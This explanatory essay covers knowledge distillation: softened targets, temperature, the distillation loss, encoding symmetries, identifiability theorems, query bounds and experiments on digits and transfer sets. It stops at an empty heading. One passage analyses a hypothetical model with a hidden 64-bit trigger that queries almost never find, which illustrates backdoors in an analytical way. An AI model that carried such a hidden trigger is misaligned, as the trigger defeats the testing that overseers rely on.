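# What knowledge distillation shows about copying a model's abilities without understanding how it encodes them

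## What distillation is and what people infer from it

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning technique that trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to reduce the computation needed to run accurate models. A large model, or a combination of many models, may be accurate but too slow to serve millions of users. A small student trained on its outputs often comes close to its accuracy with a fraction of the computation. The technique has since spread beyond that purpose. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a general way of learning in which one model supplies the training signal for another.

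Distillation does not require anyone to know how the teacher model works inside. Some people draw the broader conclusion that making a system with certain knowledge does not require understanding how a system holds that knowledge.

### From an input to a set of probabilities

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list by some of the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The lists that pass from layer to layer are the network's internal activity. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each available option. The options are categories in an image classifier and tokens, the words and word fragments that might come next, in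 a language model.

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A language model writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the whole calculation.

Logits, probabilities and sampled text all count as outputs, but the weights and internal activity do not. The network's encoding is the way its weights and internal activity hold what it has learned.

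Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from a target. A program computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. Ordinary training on labeled data uses hard targets, which assign one to the correct option and zero to every other option. For a language model, the correct option is the token that came next in an existing text. Long training of this kind produces a base model, which developers train further to make more specialized models. A model's capability on a stated class of tasks is what it can do on those tasks, measured on inputs outside its training data.

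### Soft targets and temperature

A hard target gives the student only the correct label, leaving out the probabilities the teacher assigns to the other classes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier assigns only a tiny probability to its being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. A soft target keeps this information by training the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. According to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's slides *Dark knowledge*, a hard target with N options constrains the function being learned by at most log N bits on average, which is about 3.3 bits per example for ten options.

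Distillation is difficult in practice because well-trained networks often assign nearly all the probability to one class, leaving the informative probabilities for the other classes close to zero. Hinton and colleagues described two images of a handwritten 2. For the first, the teacher gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ to the digit 3 and 10⁻⁹ to the digit 7, and for the second, it gives the reverse. These probabilities show which 2 looks more like a 3 and which looks more like a 7, but they are so small that they have almost no influence on the loss.

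Their remedy was to divide all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of option i, its softened probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all options. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose the classifier gives the BMW photograph logits of 5, 2 and 0 for three options:

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
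|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 + 0.11 = 0.27 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

At T = 4, the garbage truck gets 0.27 and the carrot 0.16, a margin of 0.11, compared with only 0.04 at T = 1. (Because of rounding, the columns may sum to 0.01 more or less than 1.) Temperature never changes the order of the options. Raising it lowers the ratio of garbage truck to carrot from about 7.4 to about 1.6, so it does not exaggerate the resemblance between a car and a truck. The higher temperature makes the probabilities of both wrong answers large enough for the loss to respond to them, so the student can learn their ranking. The student trains at the same raised temperature and is then used at T = 1.

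### The loss that matches student to teacher

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard loss in its current form:

L = α · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the softened probabilities of the teacher and student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all options of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label y, computed from the student's probabilities q₁ at temperature 1. The weight α, between zero and one, sets the balance between the teacher and label terms. The label term is optional because the teacher can score unlabeled examples. When labels were available, Hinton and colleagues got their best results by including the label term at a considerably lower weight than the teacher term.

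The factor T² looks arbitrary but follows from a short calculation. Let vᵢ be the teacher's logits and zᵢ the student's. The slope of the matching term, before the correction, with respect to one student logit is

(1 / T) · (qᵢ − pᵢ)

When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If each set of logits also averages zero, the slope reduces to approximately

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N · T²)

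Raising the temperature therefore shrinks the teacher's signal by a factor of roughly T². Multiplying by T² restores it, so an engineer can try several temperatures without changing the balance between the two terms.

By the same formula, in the limit of high temperature, the student minimizes the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. Raising the temperature shifts the emphasis of training toward relations among the wrong answers. Suppose a student has the BMW right but has swapped the other two options, with logits of 5, 0 and 2. Its matching loss, with the T² factor, is about 0.08 at T = 1 and 0.85 at T = 4. If the student's only error is a BMW logit of 4, the loss rises much less, from about 0.03 to 0.12.

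Whether a student benefits from matching its teacher's very negative logits depends on the case. Ordinary training barely constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also carry useful knowledge. Hinton and colleagues treated this as an empirical question and found that intermediate temperatures worked best when the student was much too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge.

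### Text, probabilities and internals

How much of this machinery a student's developer can use depends on what the teacher's owner lets out.

With **text only**, the developer sends prompts to the teacher and collects its replies. The prompts are the transfer set, the inputs on which the teacher gives outputs and the student trains. The replies are synthetic data, or training data written by a model. *SODA* (2026) gives the usual loss for this setting as the average of −log q(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply and q(y | x) is the probability the student gives that reply. This is ordinary language-model training on text written by the teacher. Each token of the reply is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it is a hard target. One reply to the BMW photograph would most likely read "BMW" and would not show that the teacher also gave some probability to "truck".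 Developers can make the text more informative by collecting reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer.

With **probabilities**, the developer can use the full loss given above. Partial access is also common. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide since archived, showed customers how to request the log probability of each token in a reply. They could also request up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, do not expose their logits at all.

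With access to the teacher's **internals**, the developer has its weights and can record the activity of any layer. The student can then train to reproduce that activity as well as the outputs. Teacher and student layers usually differ in width, so the loss uses an adjustable map from one to the other and penalizes the distance that remains after mapping. Another version, which Fang and colleagues call relational, compares distances between examples, so that two photographs that produce similar activity in the teacher should also do so in the student.

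Someone can have access to a model's internals without understanding them. For example, a program can adjust one list of numbers to bring it closer to another even if nobody knows what either list represents.

Papers label these levels inconsistently. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) use "black-box" for access to text alone and "white-box" for access to probabilities. *KDFP* (2026) uses "white-box" for methods that draw on internal activations, and Fang and colleagues call a teacher a black box when people can see its probabilities but not its parameters. So a claim that someone distilled a "black-box" model doesn't specify how much information the student received.

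### From compressing models to copying a function

The idea of training one network on another's outputs is older than the name "distillation", but the modern line of work starts with *Model Compression* (2006) by Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil. They wanted to replace a large ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged, with one small network. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), by Ba and Caruana, describes the method. The ensemble scores a large quantity of unlabeled data, and the small network trains on those scores without seeing the original labels. The small networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana point out that a network that mimicked the ensemble perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

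Ba and Caruana also found that small networks were often less accurate when trained directly on the original data than when trained to mimic a larger model. A small network could therefore represent the more accurate function, but the available training methods could not produce it without a larger model as an intermediate step. They concluded that the complexity of a learned function is distinct from the size and architecture best suited to learning it.

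Hinton, Vinyals and Dean took up the idea in 2015, named it distillation and replaced matching logits with the more general method of matching softened softmax outputs, which they tried on handwritten digits and speech. They suggested that few people had pursued the idea because researchers tended to identify a model's knowledge with the particular values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could survive a change of model. They proposed treating knowledge more abstractly, as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. In their slides, they advised people to "focus on the function" and forget how the models are parameterized.

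This definition was chosen for a purpose, and it is still in use. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) restates it in geometric terms, treating a network's internal coordinates as an accident of training and its output function as what determines its capability. The definition also makes the larger conclusion tempting, because if knowledge is the mapping, then whoever has reproduced the mapping has reproduced the knowledge, however it is encoded.

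### The inference in three strengths

Whether understanding is unnecessary depends on what "understanding" means. The people who train networks understand a great deal about them. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students learn in class what those lines do. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording say nobody they know feels that they grasp how the processing works.

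People understand a trained network's encoding if they can describe it well enough to predict or rebuild the behavior it produces. Distillation does not produce such a description. Lillicrap and Kording stress that the compressed networks, like the originals, are not humanly understandable in any meaningful sense.

With that settled, the inference comes in three strengths, which people often run together:

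- **(a)** People can copy a capability without understanding how the teacher encodes it.
- **(b)** People can create a capability without understanding how the resulting system encodes it.
- **(c)** Understanding an encoding gives people no power to create capabilities.

Claim (a) concerns a capability that some teacher already has, and it is close to a description of what people use distillation to do. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among distillation's purposes transferring knowledge from a closed model's behavior into an open model, without access to the closed model's internals. How much of the capability transfers, and on which inputs, has to be tested by experiment.

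Claim (b) leaves out the teacher, and its usual support comes from the way developers train large models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built." He explains that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms that emerge are poorly understood. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg made the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that a gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and have no idea how the tomato plant works. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that leading developers still admitted that they did not fully understand their models.

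Claim (c) differs from the others because it concerns what people could do with an understanding they mostly lack. Lillicrap and Kording suppose the opposite. They think a compact language for describing trained networks, if anyone found one, would let programmers write a powerful image recognizer or Go player directly, without training. Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), expresses a similar hope in *On optimism for interpretability*, that tools for reading networks will lead to "intentionally designed systems".

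Few people state (c) outright, but several well-known positions lean toward it. Potts (2025) collects and answers some of them in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One is that AI is an engineering field, better guided by concrete results than by anything as nebulous as understanding. Another is that interpretability has played no prominent part in the field's major advances. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) expresses doubt that tracing a model's neurons and circuits, which researchers have attempted for more than a decade, will ever let them engineer its behavior precisely.

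The skeptics Potts answers also appeal to Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that the contents of minds are too complex for people to build in by hand, and that researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He was objecting to programming human knowledge about space, objects or other agents into a system. Using the essay to support (c) extends his argument from what people already know about the world to what they might learn by reading a trained network.

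## Theory: what a model's outputs can and cannot reveal

Claim (a), that people can copy a capability without understanding the teacher's encoding, is partly mathematical. If many encodings produce the same outputs, a student can match the teacher's outputs without sharing its encoding, and the student's developer doesn't need to know which encoding the teacher uses. Mathematics also limits what a developer can learn from outputs, because nobody can query a model on every input and some functions take too much computation to learn in practice.

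### One function, many encodings

Suppose a layer's activity for some input is (1, 2), and the next layer multiplies these numbers by the weights (3, 1) and adds the results, giving 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Rotating the activity by 90 degrees changes any pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so the activity becomes (−2, 1). The same rotation changes the weights to (−1, 3), and the next layer still computes (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 5. Rotating only the activity would change the result to (−2) × 3 + 1 × 1 = −5.

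The same cancellation works for every input and every angle. If h is the activity, W the weights that read it and Q a rotation, then

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

because Qᵀ undoes Q. Doubling the activity and halving the weights also leaves the output alone. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* groups together all the networks that differ only by such a turn or uniform rescaling, with the compensating change in the reading weights. They form an equivalence class. Every member computes the same function, so every member gets the same score on any test of its outputs.

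Reordering the neurons in a layer also changes the list of weights but not the function. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives the example of swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders.

Networks can produce the same outputs while encoding information differently. A loss computed from outputs has the same value for all such networks, so it cannot steer a student toward the teacher's encoding. The student's starting weights, its architecture and the course of its training determine which encoding it ends up with. A loss that compares internal activity number by number can differ between networks even when their outputs match. For example, if two such networks have internal activity (1, 2) and (−2, 1), the squared distance between them is 10. *Teacher Supervision over Representation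 Equivalence Classes* reports that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, a loss of this kind rose from zero to about 700,000 per input as the internal activity was rotated.

Rotating an encoding preserves all the distances between examples, and anyone who understood the original could translate the rotated version. The symmetry therefore shows that a student need not use its teacher's coordinates, but leaves open whether it can organize its knowledge differently.

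### Exact and approximate turns in transformers

In a plain network, each neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so it could never output the −2 in the example. The turn has to happen in a separate linear step afterwards, before the next weights are applied. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* tested this on a network with one hidden layer. Turning the activity and weights together changed the outputs by only about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, while turning the activity alone changed them by as much as 25.5.

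Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, allow more freedom for rotation. Each transformer block adds its results to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Linear maps write to the stream and read from it, so an engineer can build a rotation into the weights that write to it and undo that rotation in the weights that read from it. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to shrink language models.

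The difficulty is the normalization step between blocks. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the list by its root-mean-square size, which a turn does not change. Trained models then multiply each number by its own learned gain, and a turn mixes numbers that have different gains. Take gains of 2 and 1 in the earlier example, and ignore the division, which affects both versions equally:

| | Gains left in place | Gains folded into the reading weights |
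|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 2) read by (3, 1) gives 8 | (1, 2) read by (6, 1) gives 8 |
| Turned | (−4, 1) read by (−1, 3) gives 7 | (−2, 1) read by (−1, 6) gives 8 |

With the gains left in place, most turns are only approximate symmetries, and the error depends on how widely the gains vary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if no two coordinates share the same gains, the only exact changes of this type are reorderings and sign flips. Folding the gains into the neighboring weights makes every turn exact again. LayerNorm, another common version, also subtracts the average of the list. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Engineers can fix this by moving the subtraction into the neighboring weights too.

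*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same symmetry to build wider networks that compute exactly the same function as a narrower one.

### Identical and nearly identical outputs

If a student matched its teacher's probabilities perfectly on every input, its last layer could not be very different from the teacher's. The result applies to models that turn their last internal list, f(x), into logits by multiplying it with one vector per label, as language models do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give the theorem, which builds on earlier work. When two such models with lists of equal length assign identical probabilities, a single invertible linear map A connects them:

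f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x

The theorem requires that neither the lists nor the label vectors leave any dimension unused. This condition is easy to satisfy for a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. But the theorem concerns only the last list before the softmax. It doesn't constrain how the two models compute that list, so they can have different architectures and any number of layers.

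This guarantee fails when a student matches its teacher only approximately, as real students do. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their last layers close together. Their construction rearranges the classes, so that classes with similar internal activity in one model lie far apart in the other. It then lengthens the label vectors until both models put almost all their probability on one answer for each input. The rearrangement then affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers, which contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to deal with the same weakness.

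In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, showed that matching logits does constrain the last layer. They also worked out how much a small KL divergence says about the logits. If no probability falls below τ, the average squared distance between the two models' logits is at most

(4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 options, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000. The factor in front of KL is therefore at least 23 million, so the bound is correct but not useful in practice.

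Their experiments show the gap in trained students. On an artificial task with seven labels, the teacher and all the students were 99.9% accurate. On a scale where 1 means a linear map perfectly relates the student's last layer to the teacher's, students trained with KL scored 0.58 and students trained to match logits scored 0.999. A second task used bird pictures, and the researchers trained the teacher so that a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest color from its last layer. The students trained with KL named the birds more accurately than their teacher, but a linear classifier reading their last layer identified the attribute barely more often than chance (1 in 33). For one group of logit-matched students, the classifier's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than for the teacher.

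These students differ from their teachers by more than a change of coordinates. The KL students could name birds, but someone who had learned to read crest color from the teacher could not have used the same method on the students.

### When outputs determine the weights

For some networks, outputs determine much more than the last layer. In a plain ReLU network, each neuron zeroes its own negative values, so most rotations of a hidden layer would change the outputs. Reordering the neurons would not, and neither would rescaling them, which means multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which a network's function on just part of the input space determines all its weights, up to reordering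 and rescaling.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls a network's parameters identifiable up to a group of symmetries when those symmetries connect all the weight settings that compute the same function. This holds for some architectures, and in those cases the outputs in principle determine the entire encoding, up to those symmetries. This conclusion assumes that the networks being compared share an architecture and compute exactly the same function. A student that has a different architecture, or that matches its teacher only approximately, can still encode the same abilities differently.

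Even when a teacher's outputs determine its weights, ordinary distillation usually does not recover them. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) reports this failure for students with the teacher's own size and architecture. The paper recovers the weights with a separate technique, but leaves open how many queries are enough. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, cite work that used queries to obtain the last layer of a closed production model.

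Parameter recovery is a more complete way of copying a model, but it too can succeed without an understanding of how the model encodes its abilities. Someone who recovers the weights can inspect every one of them and still not understand how the processing works, as Lillicrap and Kording described.

### Inputs outside the transfer set

Everything so far assumed agreement on all inputs, or on average over some natural range of them, but a developer sees the teacher's outputs only on the transfer set. Suppose the teacher behaves like an ordinary model unless its input contains one particular 64-bit string, which its maker picked at random. There are 2⁶⁴ possible strings, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a developer who tries n random strings has about an n / 2⁶⁴ chance of finding this trigger. For a billion queries, the chance is about one in 18 billion.

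If the developer misses the trigger, the teacher's replies are the same as those of a model without one, so no analysis of them can tell the two models apart. A student that lacks the triggered behavior would also pass a test that compares it with the teacher on random inputs. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because each ordinary reply rules out only one string as the trigger. The developer would need other information, such as a hint about the trigger or access to the teacher's weights.

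A hidden trigger is an extreme example of what a transfer set can leave out, but it can also omit a language or a type of problem. How the student handles the missing inputs depends on assumptions built into its design. If the teacher is known to compute a weighted sum of two inputs, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the two weights, which determine the output for every other input. If nothing is known about the teacher's function, those queries reveal only its outputs for those two inputs. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* argues that large networks copy well from limited data because teacher and student belong to the same family of functions, so the student fills gaps in a way that resembles the teacher. In the paper's experiments on repairing a damaged model, recovery was still limited to what the training text covered.

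According to Fang and colleagues, Phuong and Lampert proved that students that are linear classifiers, including deep ones, improve steadily as the transfer set grows. Fang and colleagues caution that the analysis does not carry over directly to broader classes of models.

### What queries can guarantee

Choosing the inputs can make learning far cheaper than waiting for random examples. Take a function of d on/off inputs that depends on only k of them, which theorists call a junta. Researchers widely believe that learning it from noisy random examples takes about dᵏ steps. A learner who can choose the inputs has a shortcut. Once it has two inputs with different outputs, it can change half of the differing positions at a time and soon isolate one that matters. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, applies an earlier result of this type to neural networks. If a network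 computes a junta, the number of queries needed to extract it grows roughly as

k log d + 2ᵏ

for a fixed chance of failure. With 100 inputs of which 5 matter, dᵏ is 10 billion, while this expression is about 65, leaving constant factors aside. The learner needs no information about the network's architecture or weights. The formula also covers the trigger. All 64 bits matter there, so the second term is 2⁶⁴.

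Golowich and colleagues proved a guarantee for something closer to a language model. Their result concerns a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every continuation followed by one more token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token. The table is far too large to write down, but if it has rank d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. A learner who has found d suitable rows can therefore describe any other beginning with d numbers. Earlier work that the paper builds on reported that many language models have tables close to low rank. It also reported a way to generate a model's replies to one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated prompts.

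The theorem provides an algorithm that learns any model whose table is close enough to low rank in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The learner must be able to submit any beginning of a text and receive the logits for the next token. Random samples of text are not enough, because even models of rank 2 can contain a noisy parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of bits in an unknown set are on, and some answers are wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can learn noisy parity from samples.

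The guarantee is only that, for any set of texts, the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to that set differ by at most a small amount ε. The copy can therefore be completely wrong about a text that the original produces with probability below ε, so this guarantee may not cover a rare trigger either.

Measured models also do not meet the theorem's assumption. In OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error of a rank-d approximation shrank roughly as 1/d⁰·¹, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. The proof needs the error to shrink as a much higher power of 1/d, a gap that Golowich and colleagues acknowledge. They also used a simplified version of the algorithm to copy Tinystories-8M, a very small language model, and the copy writes readable, if clumsy, children's stories.

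### What the teacher's internals add

Boix-Adserà defines PAC-distillation (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") as a task in which an algorithm receives sample inputs and the teacher model itself, including its weights, so it can do more than query the teacher. The algorithm must produce a simpler model that, with high probability, disagrees with the teacher on at most a small fraction of such inputs.

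Boix-Adserà's main example is a network that has learned a decision tree, a flow chart of yes/no questions about single inputs. Extracting the tree through queries alone is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. Even when all inputs are equally likely, the best query method known in 2024 took more than polynomial time. He assumes that the network encodes each intermediate step of the tree, such as "input 7 is on and input 12 is off", as a weighted sum of its internal activity, with weights of limited size. If all inputs are equally likely, the tree can then be extracted in polynomial time.

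The algorithm starts with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activity reproduces each one. It keeps those that pass, extends each by another condition and tests again. A network can represent only a limited number of combinations in this way, so the list stays manageable. The algorithm then builds the best tree from the conditions on the list.

Boix-Adserà tried it on networks trained on random trees with 100 inputs. For trees five questions deep, the method at its most thorough setting ran about 540,000 tests, or 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would need. Four of the five extracted trees were correct on essentially all inputs, and the fifth was correct on 97%.

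This result counts against claim (c), that understanding an encoding gives people no power to create capabilities. Knowing one general fact about how networks tend to encode things let the algorithm's designer find a faster way to make a working copy than any known method that doesn't use that fact. The example is narrow because the networks learned artificial trees, and Boix-Adserà notes that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express.

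He also proved that distillation can need remarkably little data. Whenever one class of models can be distilled perfectly into another, the number of sample inputs needed for an error of at most ε, with a failure probability of δ, is proportional to

log(1/δ) / ε

For 1% error and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 460 times a constant, however large the two classes are. The theorem allows unlimited computation and assumes the distiller has access to the whole teacher model.

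### What a teacher saves

A teacher that supplies only outputs can also save computation. Suppose an input's correct label is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. A good teacher returns 0.7 every time, so the student doesn't have to average out the ones and zeros as it would in ordinary training.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for generalized linear models, whose prediction is a fixed function of a weighted sum of the inputs. The student in their analysis sees only some of the teacher's inputs. Training on labels and training on the teacher's outputs lead to the same final weights. After t steps, the average of the student's weights so far scatters around that solution with covariance

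H⁻¹CH⁻¹ / t

where H describes the curvature of the loss and C the noise in each training step. Distillation removes the part of C that comes from variation in the labels. The benefit is large when labels are noisy and vanishes when each input always has the same label. In a second model, which approximates a matrix, distillation again reached the same solution and, under certain conditions, got there faster.

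The analysis of noisy labels assumes a teacher that knows the true probabilities. For imperfect teachers, Fang and colleagues report a result by Menon and colleagues that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. That teacher may not be the one that gets the most answers right.

Ba and Caruana's small networks often did better as mimics than with direct training, which seems to contradict Xie and colleagues. But the two mathematical models are simple enough that direct training eventually produces the best student, which isn't guaranteed for deep networks. Developers stop training when data or money runs out, and when they do, a method that only speeds up learning appears to produce a better final student. Xie and colleagues also cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which distilled students no longer beat directly trained ones once there was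 enough data.

Outputs can therefore be enough to copy the teacher in principle, because a complete table of them would specify its whole function. No developer can collect such a table, because querying the 64-bit strings alone would take about 585,000 years at a million queries per second. In practice, how closely the student matches the teacher depends on which inputs the transfer set covers and how much computation the developer can use. Experiments are needed to find out how close a match is possible with realistic amounts of data and computation.

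## Experiments that copy a skill through output probabilities

In 2015, Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons. They trained it on images shifted by up to two pixels and used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. It made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800 neurons and ordinary training on the labels, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

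The transfer set contained no shifted images, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that the student had also gained some of what the teacher learned from such images. However, the small network's ordinary training included nothing to prevent overfitting, which is learning quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Any measure against overfitting might therefore have produced some of the improvement, even without a teacher.

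They found a similar gain in speech recognition. One network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, the averaged predictions of ten such networks reached 61.1%, and a single network trained to match those averaged predictions reached 60.8%.

### A digit missing from the transfer set

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's transfer set, although the teacher had trained on 3s as usual. The student made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. It therefore recognized 877 of those images, or 87%, without having seen a 3 in training.

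Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3 was much too low. A bias is a constant that the network adds to an option's logit whatever the input is. When Hinton and colleagues raised the bias for 3 by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, with only 14 on 3s, which meant the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s.

The student learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. In the earlier example of two images of a 2, the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. At a temperature of 20, the teacher gives "3" about half as much probability as "2" for the first image, and "7" about a third as much. For the second image, "7" gets about half as much as "2", and "3" about a third. To match both targets, the student has to raise its logit for 3 in response to the strokes that make the first image look more like a 3.

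Other digits can supply other parts of a 3's shape. An 8 with a gap on its left side, or a 5 with a wide lower curve, might get a higher probability of being a 3 than most 8s and 5s. Over tens of thousands of images, training links many such features to the student's logit for 3. A real 3 has most of these features, which raises that logit.

The bias was too low because 3 was never the right answer in the transfer set. Adding 3.5 multiplies the odds of 3 against every other digit by about 33 for every image, so the correction contains no information about what a 3 looks like. Hinton and colleagues chose its size using the results on the test images, so the 98.6% is slightly inflated, but the 87% was measured without the correction.

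"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also reports an experiment with a transfer set containing only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%.

Digits resemble one another, so these probabilities might carry only similarities that are already visible in the images. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft targets can also carry facts that follow no pattern. They gave random points random labels and trained a teacher until it memorized them all. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft targets for some of the points and tested it on the rest. In one example, with three labels and 60% of the points used to train the student, it classified about 50% of the remaining points correctly. A student trained on the labels alone got about 30%,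 no better than guessing. Random labels can't be predicted from one another, so the extra accuracy must have come from the teacher.

In another experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped when the teacher had memorized them but had not yet learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of the memorized sums answered all the other memorized ones correctly, but did as badly as the teacher on sums outside its training data. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft targets are almost hard, the students' performance no longer depended on which teacher they had.

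### Transfer sets of unrelated images and noise

If images of 2s and 8s can teach a student to recognize 3s, images that contain no digits might work too. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) replaced the original training images with images from other datasets and with random noise. They tested the students on MNIST, FMNIST (pictures of clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of things). The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

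| Transfer set | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 99.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 69.7 |
| Photographs from other collections | 99.0 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 67.2 |
| Computer-generated scenes | 98.5 | 83.4 | 75.8 | 22.3 |
| Random noise | 95.8 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 18.2 |
| Random noise, not balanced | 89.0 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 3.3 |

Balancing the images across classes made a large difference. A teacher puts most noise images into a few classes, so the student gets little information about the others. For the middle three rows of the table, Nayak and colleagues ran each image through the teacher and kept roughly equal numbers for each class. They also added altered copies of the images. A student trained on unbalanced noise without those copies reached only 14.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

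Many of the photographs used with MNIST show house numbers, which makes that result less surprising. The noise results are better evidence that a student can learn to recognize things absent from its transfer set, but they also show that this is much harder with 100 classes.

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) went further and made an entire transfer set from one photograph by cropping, rotating and recoloring it many times. When student and teacher had the same design, the student reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for a student trained on the original images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.8% and 78.1%. A student also reached 69% on ImageNet, even though almost none of its 1,000 categories appeared in the photograph.

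The student's accuracy depended on the picture used. A smaller student reached 66.1% on CIFAR-100 with a crowded picture of animals, 39.7% with a Hubble telescope image and 19.5% with pure noise. Detailed pictures generally worked better, probably because their crops contain more of the edges and textures found in the test images.

Asano and Saeed also limited what the student received from the teacher. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, the student reached 68.7% accuracy with the teacher's full probabilities, 64.7% with only its five most likely classes and 60.8% with only its top answer. The smaller probabilities helped, but the student learned most of the skill without them.

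### A student made of logic gates

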